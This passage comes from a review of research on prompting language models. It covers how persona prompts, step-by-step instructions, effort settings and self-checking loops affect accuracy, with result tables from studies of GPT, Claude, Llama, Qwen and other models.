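Names and colors also lower accuracy, so some of the loss under a weak persona may come from the extra sentence rather than its meaning, though the rise in accuracy with education suggests that the meaning matters too. A model told that it is uneducated may also, like the math rookie, just be following instructions. This would show that the model can answer below its ability when told to, but not that it was doing so without the instruction.

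### Answers that sound more expert

Many users want advice or explanations, which a persona could improve without changing a model's multiple-choice score. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without being told which prompt had produced it.

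They compared giving the model no role with giving it a generic role ("You are an expert economist") or a detailed description from a set of 38. For each question, a program chose the description either by its similarity to the question or by having a language model pick from the most similar ones.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
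| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Detailed role, chosen by similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 |
| Detailed role, chosen by a model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

The generic expert prompt made answers deeper and less clear by almost the same amount, and left accuracy unchanged. The detailed roles increased depth and reduced clarity even more. Xiao and colleagues wrote those roles to encourage professional terminology, which may partly explain why the model sounded more specialized.

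Whether the change was worthwhile depended on the type of question. Averaged over all qualities, the best detailed role scored slightly higher than no role on requests for advice (4.403 against 4.376) but lower on requests for an explanation (4.319 against 4.435). A cardiologist's extra caution may help someone with chest pain, but someone who asks how interest rates bring down inflation mostly gets more jargon.

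The accuracy ratings are also a model's judgments, since these questions had no answer key. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists known biases of model judges, including a preference for longer answers and for a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. The detailed roles made answers substantially longer, and expert roles might make them sound more confident.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found, however, that judges respond differently to padding. Several preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. If Haiku 4.5 shares Claude's preference, length alone doesn't explain the higher ratings for depth. A bias toward expert tone could still explain some of them, but it would also tend to raise the accuracy ratings of answers in an expert's voice. Those ratings didn't rise, so a hidden gain in accuracy is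 less likely.

Hu and colleagues found a clearer conflict between how convincing answers sound and how accurate they are. When Mistral-7B rated its own answers to math questions one at a time, it rated those it had written as a mathematician higher in 68 out of 100 cases. But on the math questions in MT-Bench, which a different model scored, the mathematician persona lowered Mistral's score from 9.05 to 6.10. One question asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without the persona, Mistral correctly answered 35/36, because only a double one gives less. With the persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3.

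The two sets of math questions were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral was rewarding the persona's longer, step-by-step answers. They switched to showing the judge both answers side by side, twice, in reversed order the second time, and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times. The result also fits poorly with the habit view, because here the persona led to more written steps and worse math.

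Stronger praise can also improve judged quality. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts that ended by calling the model "world-class" at a task with prompts that called it "skilled". The judge preferred the answers to the "world-class" prompts in 74.4% of comparisons for essays, but only 54.4% for translations, which is within the margin of error of no effect. The word made the most difference on tasks where quality is largely a matter of taste.

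A persona may also affect a model's decisions less than it affects the model's prose. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, gave language models 50 personas for a board game of world conquest. Before each game, the model set priorities, such as attacking only with superior numbers, and a program used them to choose moves. When the model set the priorities directly, they varied little from persona to persona. Strategic personas led to better play only when the model first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a fixed formula turned its answers into priorities.

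### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They took requests from real chat logs in which a user had assigned a role, and made a copy of each without the role. They gave both versions the same constraints that a program could check, such as a required number of sections or a fixed closing phrase. A language model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged most other qualities of the answers against checklists.

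The table shows how much the role changed each score for four of the eight models, in percentage points of the scale.

| Model | Constraints followed | Domain correctness | Expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +4.5 | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +1.6 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +9.1 | +19.3 |

The gain in depth seems real. It remained when Ji and colleagues controlled for length and when judges from other companies rescored 200 pairs, and human annotators mostly agreed with the original judge about depth. In one case, a user asked for a framework and code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model produced a description of a generic prediction system. With only "as a data scientist" added, its answer covered how to handle the small number of sepsis cases in the data and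 included a warning that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth, perhaps because it already answered at that level.

The extra detail wasn't always supported. Of Qwen3.5-397B's answers with a role, 7.3% contained unsupported details, most often statistics or the names of people and institutions. Answers without a role had slightly fewer such problems, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for length, since longer answers have more room for invented details.

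The correctness scores don't show whether the role made these models more accurate, because the direction of the effect changed with the judge. Testing accuracy would require questions with known answers. The fall in constraints followed is more reliable, since a program checked them and controlling for length didn't change the result. The fall is also surprisingly large for such a small change in wording. A user who needs exactly eight sentences and a fixed closing phrase would do better to leave the role out.

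## Which gains remain after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Training can make a prompt such as "think step by step" useless by teaching the model to do what the prompt asks without being told. A prompt can also be useless because what it changes doesn't affect accuracy, as when a role only adds professional vocabulary to an answer. In both cases, adding the prompt doesn't raise the model's score. To tell them apart, a researcher can forbid the behavior the prompt asks for and see whether accuracy falls. If it does, the behavior still helps, but the model no longer needs a prompt to produce it.

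### Steps the model writes anyway

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared three instructions on LLaDA-8B, an instruction-tuned model, using about 250 GSM8K math problems. The first told the model to give only the final answer. The second specified only the wording of the last line, and the third added "Let's think step by step" to the second.

| Instruction | Answers containing reasoning | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
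|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0% | 4 | 45.7% |
| Wording of the last line | 96.4% | 277 | 77.7% |
| Wording of the last line, plus "Let's think step by step" | 100% | 284 | 72.9% |

The model still scored 32 points lower when it couldn't write out its steps. But it wrote them in nearly every answer even when the prompt asked only for a particular last line, so the careful-reasoning instruction had almost nothing to add.

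The instruction may even have slightly reduced accuracy, which fell from 76.9% to 74.3% on the remaining 1,069 test questions. This drop is probably specific to the type of model. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so it can fill in the final answer before the reasoning that appears above it. With the instruction, the answer was filled in before at least half of the reasoning in 24.5% of responses, up from 15.9% without it. When the researchers made the model fill in the blanks roughly from left to right, it scored 82.5% without the instruction and 83.2% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

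Some models that always write from left to right still benefit from the instruction. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three tuned models on GSM8K, first with the problem alone and then with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's response.

| Model | Problem alone | With the instruction | Share of errors removed |
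|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 43% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 20% |

The last column adjusts for models with fewer errors having less to gain. Even with this adjustment, the instruction helped Llama, a general-purpose assistant, much more than Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for multi-step mathematics. Instruction tuning alone therefore doesn't make the instruction redundant. Its benefit seems to depend on whether training already taught the model to reason before it answers.

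Pushkin and colleagues give an example in which Llama answered before reasoning. The task was to find how much water is left in a mixture of two drinks after a spill. Llama opened with "16 liters", then calculated the correct answer, 15, but kept going and returned to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got it right. The researchers chose this problem to show the contrast, and Llama sometimes reasons well without help. But requiring the response to begin with "Let's think step by step" prevents Llama from opening with a number, which could account for much of its 14-point gain. That would fit the finding by Wei and colleagues that reasoning after the answer gives almost no benefit.

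The gains from worked examples have lasted less well than those from the instruction. With up to 16 examples from GSM8K's training set, Llama's best score was 80.3%, 13 points above its score on the problem alone, while Mathstral's best was 74.2%, almost 10 points below its score on the problem alone. Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own correct solutions, so the style of the human solutions apparently caused the drop. The paper describes a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An example shows the model that it should write steps, but also pushes it to copy someone else's way of writing them. A model that already writes steps doesn't need the guidance, so the example only distracts it.

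Some of the apparent benefit of worked examples comes from showing the model the answer format rather than improving its reasoning. With one example, the same Qwen2.5 solutions scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's special format and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. With 16 examples, the program's figure rose to 81.1%, mostly because the model had picked up the format. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about recent strong models, including the Qwen2.5 series. Examples mainly brought the output into the expected format, and the models tended to ignore them and follow the instructions.

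### The same models before and after tuning

Llama and Mathstral differ in much more than their tendency to show their working. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between base models and tuned versions of the same models. It tests Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The deliberation instruction was a comment above the problem telling the model to think step by step before implementing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with changes calculated from unrounded scores.

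| Model | Plain | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Base, 7 billion | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Base, 14 billion | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Tuned, 1.5 billion | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Tuned, 7 billion | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Tuned, 14 billion | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |

The instruction helped all three base models, the largest one most. After tuning, it hurt the smallest model and made no significant difference to the other two, one of which solved one fewer problem and the other four more. Tuning helped far more than the instruction did, since each tuned model scored at least 39 points higher without the instruction than its base version did with it. On two other sets of programming problems, the instruction again helped the smallest model before tuning and hurt it afterward, but only by about 3 or 4 points each way.

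Part of the smallest tuned model's drop in score came from a length limit. The researchers stopped every response at 512 tokens, so a long explanation could leave too few tokens to finish the code. The instruction lengthened this model's average response from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share of responses that hit the limit without a complete block of code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of those responses failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that the limit accounts for about 5 of the 15 points lost.

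A higher limit would therefore have reduced the loss but not removed it. Even among responses that fit within the limit, the share that worked fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. The paper suggests that the explanations compete with the code. Such a small model may also reason badly and then follow its own bad plan, much as the small models tested by Wei and colleagues wrote fluent steps that made no sense. The limit mattered less for the tuned 14-billion-parameter model, since 71.7% of its responses that reached the limit already contained complete code.

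Response lengths complicate the case for the computation view, which the gains in the base models seem to support. If the instruction had made the smallest base model write out its reasoning before the code, its responses should have become longer, but their average length fell from 317 tokens to 253. The share that ran into the limit also fell, from 48.2% to 38.4%, which by itself would have raised the score from about 10% to about 12%. Most of the gain came from finished responses, of which 34% worked with the instruction and 19% without it.

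The researchers' explanation is that a base model treats the comment as documentation, which in its training data tends to come just before a working program. Response length can't show whether the comment works this way or by prompting reasoning, because base models often ramble after solving a problem, and a response that included some reasoning could still be shorter overall if the model stopped sooner. The scores for other comments are better evidence. On half of the HumanEval problems, the smallest base model solved 4.9% with no comment, 15.9% with the step-by-step comment and 22.0% with a comment that didn't ask for reasoning, only for type hints, which are labels for the kind of data each part of a program handles. All 11 comments in the study beat having no comment.

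The plain prompt was probably a poor prompt for these base models, as it was for GPT-3 in translation. That would also explain why the largest base model solved slightly fewer problems than the middle one with a plain prompt, since the larger model is unlikely to be worse at programming. The paper gives response lengths only for the smallest model, so some of the 28.7-point gain at 14 billion parameters may still come from reasoning.

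The study also tried a comment that began "As an expert", which allows a rare comparison of both kinds of prompt on one model before and after tuning. If tuning already makes the model write like a competent author, the comment should help the base model more. On the same half of HumanEval (82 problems), it helped the tuned model more. With the comment, the smallest base model solved 7 problems instead of 4, and its tuned version solved 46 instead of 39. But the numbers are small, and the expert comment happened to be the best of the 12 options for the tuned model. On 250 problems from another set, the base model solved one more problem with the comment and the tuned model solved one fewer, so the tuned model's larger gain on HumanEval may well be luck.

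The deliberation instruction had little effect on another model in the study, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either the base or the tuned version, and the tuned version's responses grew only from 169 to 171 tokens. Responses that short were probably little more than code, which suggests the model wasn't already reasoning without the instruction. A simple classifier could detect the instruction from the model's early layers, even though the model's output barely changed. Base models don't always benefit either. The base CodeLlama-7B's solve rate fell by 6.7 percentage points with the instruction.

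### What reinforcement learning does to personas

Ghoshal and colleagues studied instruction tuning, but developers now also make heavy use of RLVR, which rewards only correct answers. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether RLVR makes a model's accuracy depend less on its persona. Its persona stability score is the model's accuracy under its worst persona divided by its accuracy under its best. A model that scores 40% under its worst persona and 50% under its best has a stability score of 0.8, and a score of 1 means the persona makes no difference.

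Released models from three families answered MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, under 16 personas ranging from a math expert to a kindergartener. Qwen3 models, which had either gone through RLVR or learned from larger models that had, scored between 0.88 and 0.97 for stability. Llama models, whose training didn't include RLVR, scored between 0.50 and 0.93. Gemma models, whose training combined several kinds of reward, scored in much the same range as Llama. More accurate models tend to be more stable, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma3-4B both solved roughly two thirds of the problems under most personas, yet their stability scores were 0.97 and 0.70.

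A model's accuracy can vary across personas even if an expert role doesn't improve it. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.8% as a math expert and 72.6% as a carpenter. Its lowest score, 67.5%, came when the prompt called it "dumb". Without that persona, its stability score would rise from 0.93 to about 0.97. As in the accuracy studies on tuned assistants, the persona mattered mainly when the prompt told the model to be bad at the task.

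### The theory of reweighting

Oh and colleagues also explain in theory why RLVR should have this effect. A number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. The best possible trade-off between this penalty and the reward multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If the model has a probability μ of answering a question correctly under some persona before training, its probability afterwards is:

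e^(1/β) · μ / (e^(1/β) · μ + 1 − μ)

Suppose e^(1/β) is 10, and the model is right 30% of the time under one persona and 50% under another. Of ten responses under the weaker persona, three are right and seven are wrong. Counting each right response ten times gives 30 right against 7 wrong, so the model is now right about 81% of the time. The same calculation for the stronger persona gives 50 against 5, or about 91%. The gap has halved from 20 points to about 10, and the stability score has risen from 0.60 to 0.89.

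The same reasoning can be applied to what the paper calls style, an unobserved mix of tone, vocabulary and formatting that plays a role similar to the kind of author *a* in the probability formula. Training multiplies the weight of each style by the following factor, then rescales:

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · (accuracy in that style)

The paper describes this as a filter that favors competent styles, but the filter is weak unless a style almost never leads to a right answer. In the invented example of a base model, ordinary authors were right 40% of the time and experts, who had a weight of 0.2, were right 80% of the time. If those figures apply to a single question and e^(1/β) is again 10, the factors are 4.6 for ordinary authors and 8.2 for experts. The experts' weight rises only from 0.20 to 0.31, and it can't exceed one third however large the reward is.

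That shift alone would raise overall accuracy from 48% to 52%. The formula gives 90%, because training also favors the correct reasoning *within* each style. Ordinary authors are now right 87% of the time and experts 98%. On this theory, then, nearly all of the benefit of RLVR comes from better reasoning and very little from imitating a better author. (Better here means that the model more reliably produces reasoning it could already produce, since multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.)

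### A smaller effect in practice

Oh and colleagues directly tested the effect of training. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, on GSM8K in different ways, then tested each copy on MATH500 under the 16 personas.

| Further training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 |
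| Ordinary RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| RLVR with a random persona in each prompt | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 |

Ordinary RLVR raised stability from 0.619 to 0.675 and narrowed the gap between the best and worst personas from 17.4 points to 15.6. Imitating worked solutions lowered the best score by almost 9 points, which is the only reason it seems to have done much better on these measures. A high stability score therefore does not always mean better answers.

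Even the modest rise under RLVR is uncertain. In the survey of released models, the same Llama model scored 0.715 for stability on MATH500 with no further training. That differs from the experiment's score for the model before RLVR by more than the rise attributed to RLVR. On easy programming problems, ordinary RLVR slightly lowered stability, from 0.741 to 0.721.

A small effect is consistent with the theory. The training was light, with one pass through a set of school math problems. Applying the formula to the average scores gives an increase in the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by a factor of about 1.2 or 1.3, compared with 10 in the worked case. The paper's guarantee also covers only models trained with personas in their prompts. Ordinary RLVR doesn't include personas, so a persona can lead the model into a style that training hardly changed. This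 fits the much larger rise, to 0.818, when the researchers included personas in training, even though the test used different ones.

The guarantee also applies to one question at a time, so it may not hold for a benchmark's average score. Suppose a test has two questions. One persona has a 50% chance of solving each, and another always solves question A and never solves question B. Both average 50%, so the stability score is 1. If training multiplies the weight of correct responses by 10, the first persona's chance on each question rises to 91%, but the second persona's results can't change. The averages are then 91% and 50%, and the stability score falls to 0.55.

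Stability could also rise because the model stops playing the persona. Oh and colleagues had a language model compare the solutions that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote while playing a kindergartener. It judged Llama's more like a kindergartener's in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen's in 33.0%, with ties in the rest. These models differ in many ways besides RLVR. In the controlled experiment, ordinary RLVR only slightly lowered Llama's score for staying in character on a separate role-playing test, from 3.19 to 3.06.

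With personas in the training prompts, that score rose to 3.41, but accuracy on math became less dependent on the persona. A model can apparently learn to talk like a character without reasoning like one. An identity prompt would still change such a model's writing, which may be what the user wants, but it would be a poor way to get a more accurate answer.

### From instructions to effort settings

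OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison suggested thinking of such models as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick. The trick has since largely disappeared from developers' advice. OpenAI now lists its o-series guide, which tells users to avoid the phrase, as legacy documentation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* mentions neither step-by-step instructions nor expert roles. Its sample prompts mostly provide information or decisions that the model can't supply, such as who will read a document, which decisions need the user's approval and what conventions a codebase follows.

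Users control the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the levels for GPT-6.1 Sol run from "low" to "max", and a program can raise the effort partway through a conversation for a hard problem and lower it for routine follow-ups. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI recommends starting at "medium".

Anthropic's models work in a similar way. Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent Claude models always have thinking turned on, and Anthropic says that how much they think depends on the effort level the user sets and the complexity of the request. An easy question may still get an immediate answer. Older Claude models let users set a maximum number of thinking tokens, but newer ones reject that setting.

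For a researcher, an effort setting is cleaner than a sentence in the prompt because it gives the model no hint about the author. But it changes more than the length of the reasoning. Anthropic calls effort a "behavioral signal" and says that raising it also leads Claude to use more tools and check more of its work. A gain from higher effort could therefore come from a web search or a test run rather than from longer reasoning.

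Deliberation instructions can still be useful when a model doesn't reason by default. For example, OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, OpenAI advised asking for an outline of the steps. That advice should also make sense for these two models with reasoning off, because they can then work through a problem only in the written answer.

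For models that reason, the instructions that remain useful mostly adjust when and how they do it. Anthropic said in 2025 guidance that Claude often did better when told to think deeply about a problem than when given a list of steps, because it might find a better method than the user's. Anthropic now suggests asking Claude to reflect on tool results before deciding what to do next. It also offers wording to limit deliberation, which the models of 2022 didn't need. For example, a prompt can tell Claude Opus 4.6 to choose an approach and stick to it unless new information contradicts its reasoning.

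These guides are recommendations from the companies that sell the models, and they don't include scores with and without each prompt. They are still reasonable evidence of which problems customers run into, and models failing to write out their steps no longer seems to be one of them.

Among deliberation instructions, asking the model to check its finished work has lasted best. OpenAI advises users to have GPT-6.2 verify that it has completed everything they asked for, and says that higher effort can help it persist through the final checks on long tasks. But in its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI warns that Astra may run broader tests than a small change to a program requires, and supplies a prompt that tells the model when to stop.

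## Whether asking a model to check its own work helps

A model usually checks its finished work in a loop. It drafts an answer, writes a critique of the draft, and revises the draft to address the critique. It can repeat the last two steps until it finds nothing wrong or reaches a set number of rounds.

### When a check raises accuracy

A review can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its review fixes a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils one in 20 of the right ones. It gains five answers and loses four, so it ends with 81. In general, if *A* is the accuracy of the drafts, *c* the share of wrong answers fixed and *s* the share of right answers spoiled, then:

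change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) · *c* − *A* · *s*

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to describe self-revision. The table shows the results of applying the invented review above (*c* = 25%, *s* = 5%) to three models.

| Accuracy of drafts | Gained | Lost | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 81% |
| 95% | 1.25 | 4.75 | 91.5% |

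The same self-review helps a weak model and harms a strong one, because the strong model has few wrong answers to fix and many right answers it could change to wrong ones. A model that starts at 95% accuracy must fix wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it changes right ones just to break even.

The formula also shows why detecting errors matters. If the model picked drafts at random and redid them with the same skill, it would on average fix as many answers as it spoiled. A review can help only if the model flags wrong drafts more often than right ones, or if its second attempts are better than its first, perhaps because it writes out more of its reasoning.

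More rounds don't remove the problem. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards *c* / (*c* + *s*), about 83% in this example, wherever it starts. If the review never spoils a right answer, accuracy can keep rising. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the formula for this case, which predicts a rise from 80% to 95% in five rounds when *c* is 25%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a model may never fix some of its errors. In one test in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), a small model started at 18.3% accuracy and scored 19.2%, 18.3%, 17.5%, 20.0% and 16.7% over the next five rounds.

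### Where the early gains came from

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested the loop on seven tasks with up to four rounds. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
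| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The first two rows show how often each version won when GPT-4 compared them head to head, rather than ordinary before-and-after scores. The refined replies won about three quarters of the time, which is still a large advantage.

The gains were mostly on open-ended tasks, where a reader can easily see that a reply is dull. Math errors are harder to spot because a wrong step can look just like a right one. When ChatGPT reviewed its own math solutions, its feedback was that everything looked good 94% of the time. GPT-3.5's math accuracy rose slightly, from 64.1% to 68.9%, when the researchers told it which answers were wrong, while ordinary self-refinement left its accuracy unchanged.

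Some of the other gains came from information in the critique prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the first prompt in the concepts task didn't clearly tell the model to use all the concepts, but the critique prompt did. With the original prompts, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

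### Using the answer key to decide when to stop

Huang and colleagues found a more serious problem in earlier studies of reasoning. Those studies compared the model's answer with the answer key after each round and stopped once the answer was right. The table shows the results with and without the key, after up to two rounds. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

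| Model and test | First answer | Key decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

With the key, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so *s* is zero and accuracy can't fall. Even guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong on its first try. A program that tried two of the remaining four options at random on those questions would find the right one half the time and raise accuracy to 87.9%, close to the reported 89.7%.

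Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its answer to 74.7% of the math problems, and its changes more often spoiled right answers than fixed wrong ones. The review prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral wordings on other models. After one round of review, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%. GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0%, but that test had only 200 questions, so the smallest fall was a single question. The wording affected how far accuracy fell, but none of the three raised it on either of the two benchmarks.

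The checking loop also requires extra model calls, which a user could use for independent attempts instead. In the same study, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Later results are more favorable and show that self-correction sometimes helps with reasoning. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), the Self-Refine method raised average accuracy across several models from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 81.8% on MATH. Its largest gain, from 18.6% to 40.7% on a set of hard science questions called GPQA, is suspicious because guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Many of the first answers may have been marked wrong for reasons such as their format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that format repair can be mistaken for self-correction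 in small and mid-sized models.

### Errors that a model misses in its own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the needed knowledge or because it doesn't apply knowledge it has. Tsui (2025) separated these explanations in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The table shows how often 14 models without reasoning training then reached the right answer. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

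| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Errors inserted into school math solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real errors from other models' math solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two columns the self-correction blind spot. It is the relative drop in a model's success at correcting errors when they are in its own reply instead of the user's message, and it averaged 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, since the errors are the same in both places. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less than "Wait".

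The habit view explains this well. Tsui counted such words in training data and found a median of zero per example in ordinary instruction-tuning sets, compared with 30 and 170 in two large sets written by reasoning models. Training on polished answers gives an assistant many examples of correcting a user but few of stopping to correct itself.

Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Over 98% of the examples weren't about math, yet after training the model corrected 36.3% of the school math errors inserted into its own replies, up from 1.9%. The examples taught it very little math, so the model had learned a general habit of reconsidering.

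Whose turn the text belongs to also matters, which is closer to the author-simulation view. Tsui measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between the two conditions. Shifting Llama's activity towards the pattern for a user's message raised its correction of the school math errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so the word seems to work through a different mechanism. The experiment doesn't show whether the model responds to who wrote the text or only to where it comes in the conversation.

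The blind spot probably matters less for a model's real mistakes. When Tsui put small models' own errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. The main tests also contained only wrong answers, so they measure how often "Wait" leads to a fix but not how often it would make a right answer wrong.

### Self-correction learned in training

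Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. On average, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 56.7% of the errors in its own replies, and 90.2% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, learned to check its work through reinforcement learning and corrected 90.8%.

Much of what reasoning models write after reaching an answer doesn't change that answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in eight models' reasoning with the final one and found that final accuracy depended mostly on the first. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. Another reasoning model, QwQ, fixed none and made three correct answers wrong.

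These findings are compatible with Tsui's because they concern checks made after a complete answer, whereas a reasoning model can also catch a bad step before it reaches an answer. Tsui also planted the errors, many of which were easy to spot, while the errors left in a reasoning model's first answer are ones it has already missed.

The same problem appears outside math. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task: supplying test questions without copying existing ones. A second attempt after reflection raised the pass rate, but 85% of reflection attempts repeated the same kind of failure. In one case, o4-mini's output mentioned the rule against copying but still included a prohibited question. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models.

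Training a model to correct itself more often doesn't always make it more accurate. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some training methods produced many corrections but lower final accuracy, while its own methods reached higher accuracy with fewer corrections. The model has to learn when to leave an answer alone, which is most important for strong models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors. By the net-gain formula, it would lose accuracy overall if it changed more than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

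### A separate reviewer

If models catch errors more readily in someone else's text, a second model might review better than the first. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) supports this. A model that reviewed its own answers detected the most errors, but its final accuracy didn't improve. A cheaper model from another family detected fewer errors yet produced the largest gain in accuracy, with no observed harm. One reason was that the first model left its answer unchanged after 41% of its own rejections, compared with 14% of the other model's.

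For coding agents, which can run programs and read the results, the difference between self-checking and independent review is less clear. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), the best form of self-checking raised accuracy by 6.0 points on one benchmark and 6.2 on another. The best form of independent review raised it by 9.5 and 6.6 points, at lower cost.

Self-checking therefore did help these agents. An agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, without relying on its own judgment. The models in 2023 got similar help from the answer key, but a real user can have tests without having an answer key. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* likewise concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available, or after large-scale training for it.

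### Telling the model when to change its answer

Without outside feedback, the prompt can still set a rule for when to change an answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, used an AI agent to search for better prompts for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. In one case, the agent saw Llama calculate 40 correctly, then recalculate in a different way during its check and change the answer to 80. The agent tried two instructions to prevent this:

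| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| If a check gives a different result, "carefully identify the specific error before changing your answer" | 90.8% |
| Trust the step-by-step work, and change the answer only if you can point to a specific error | 88.0% |

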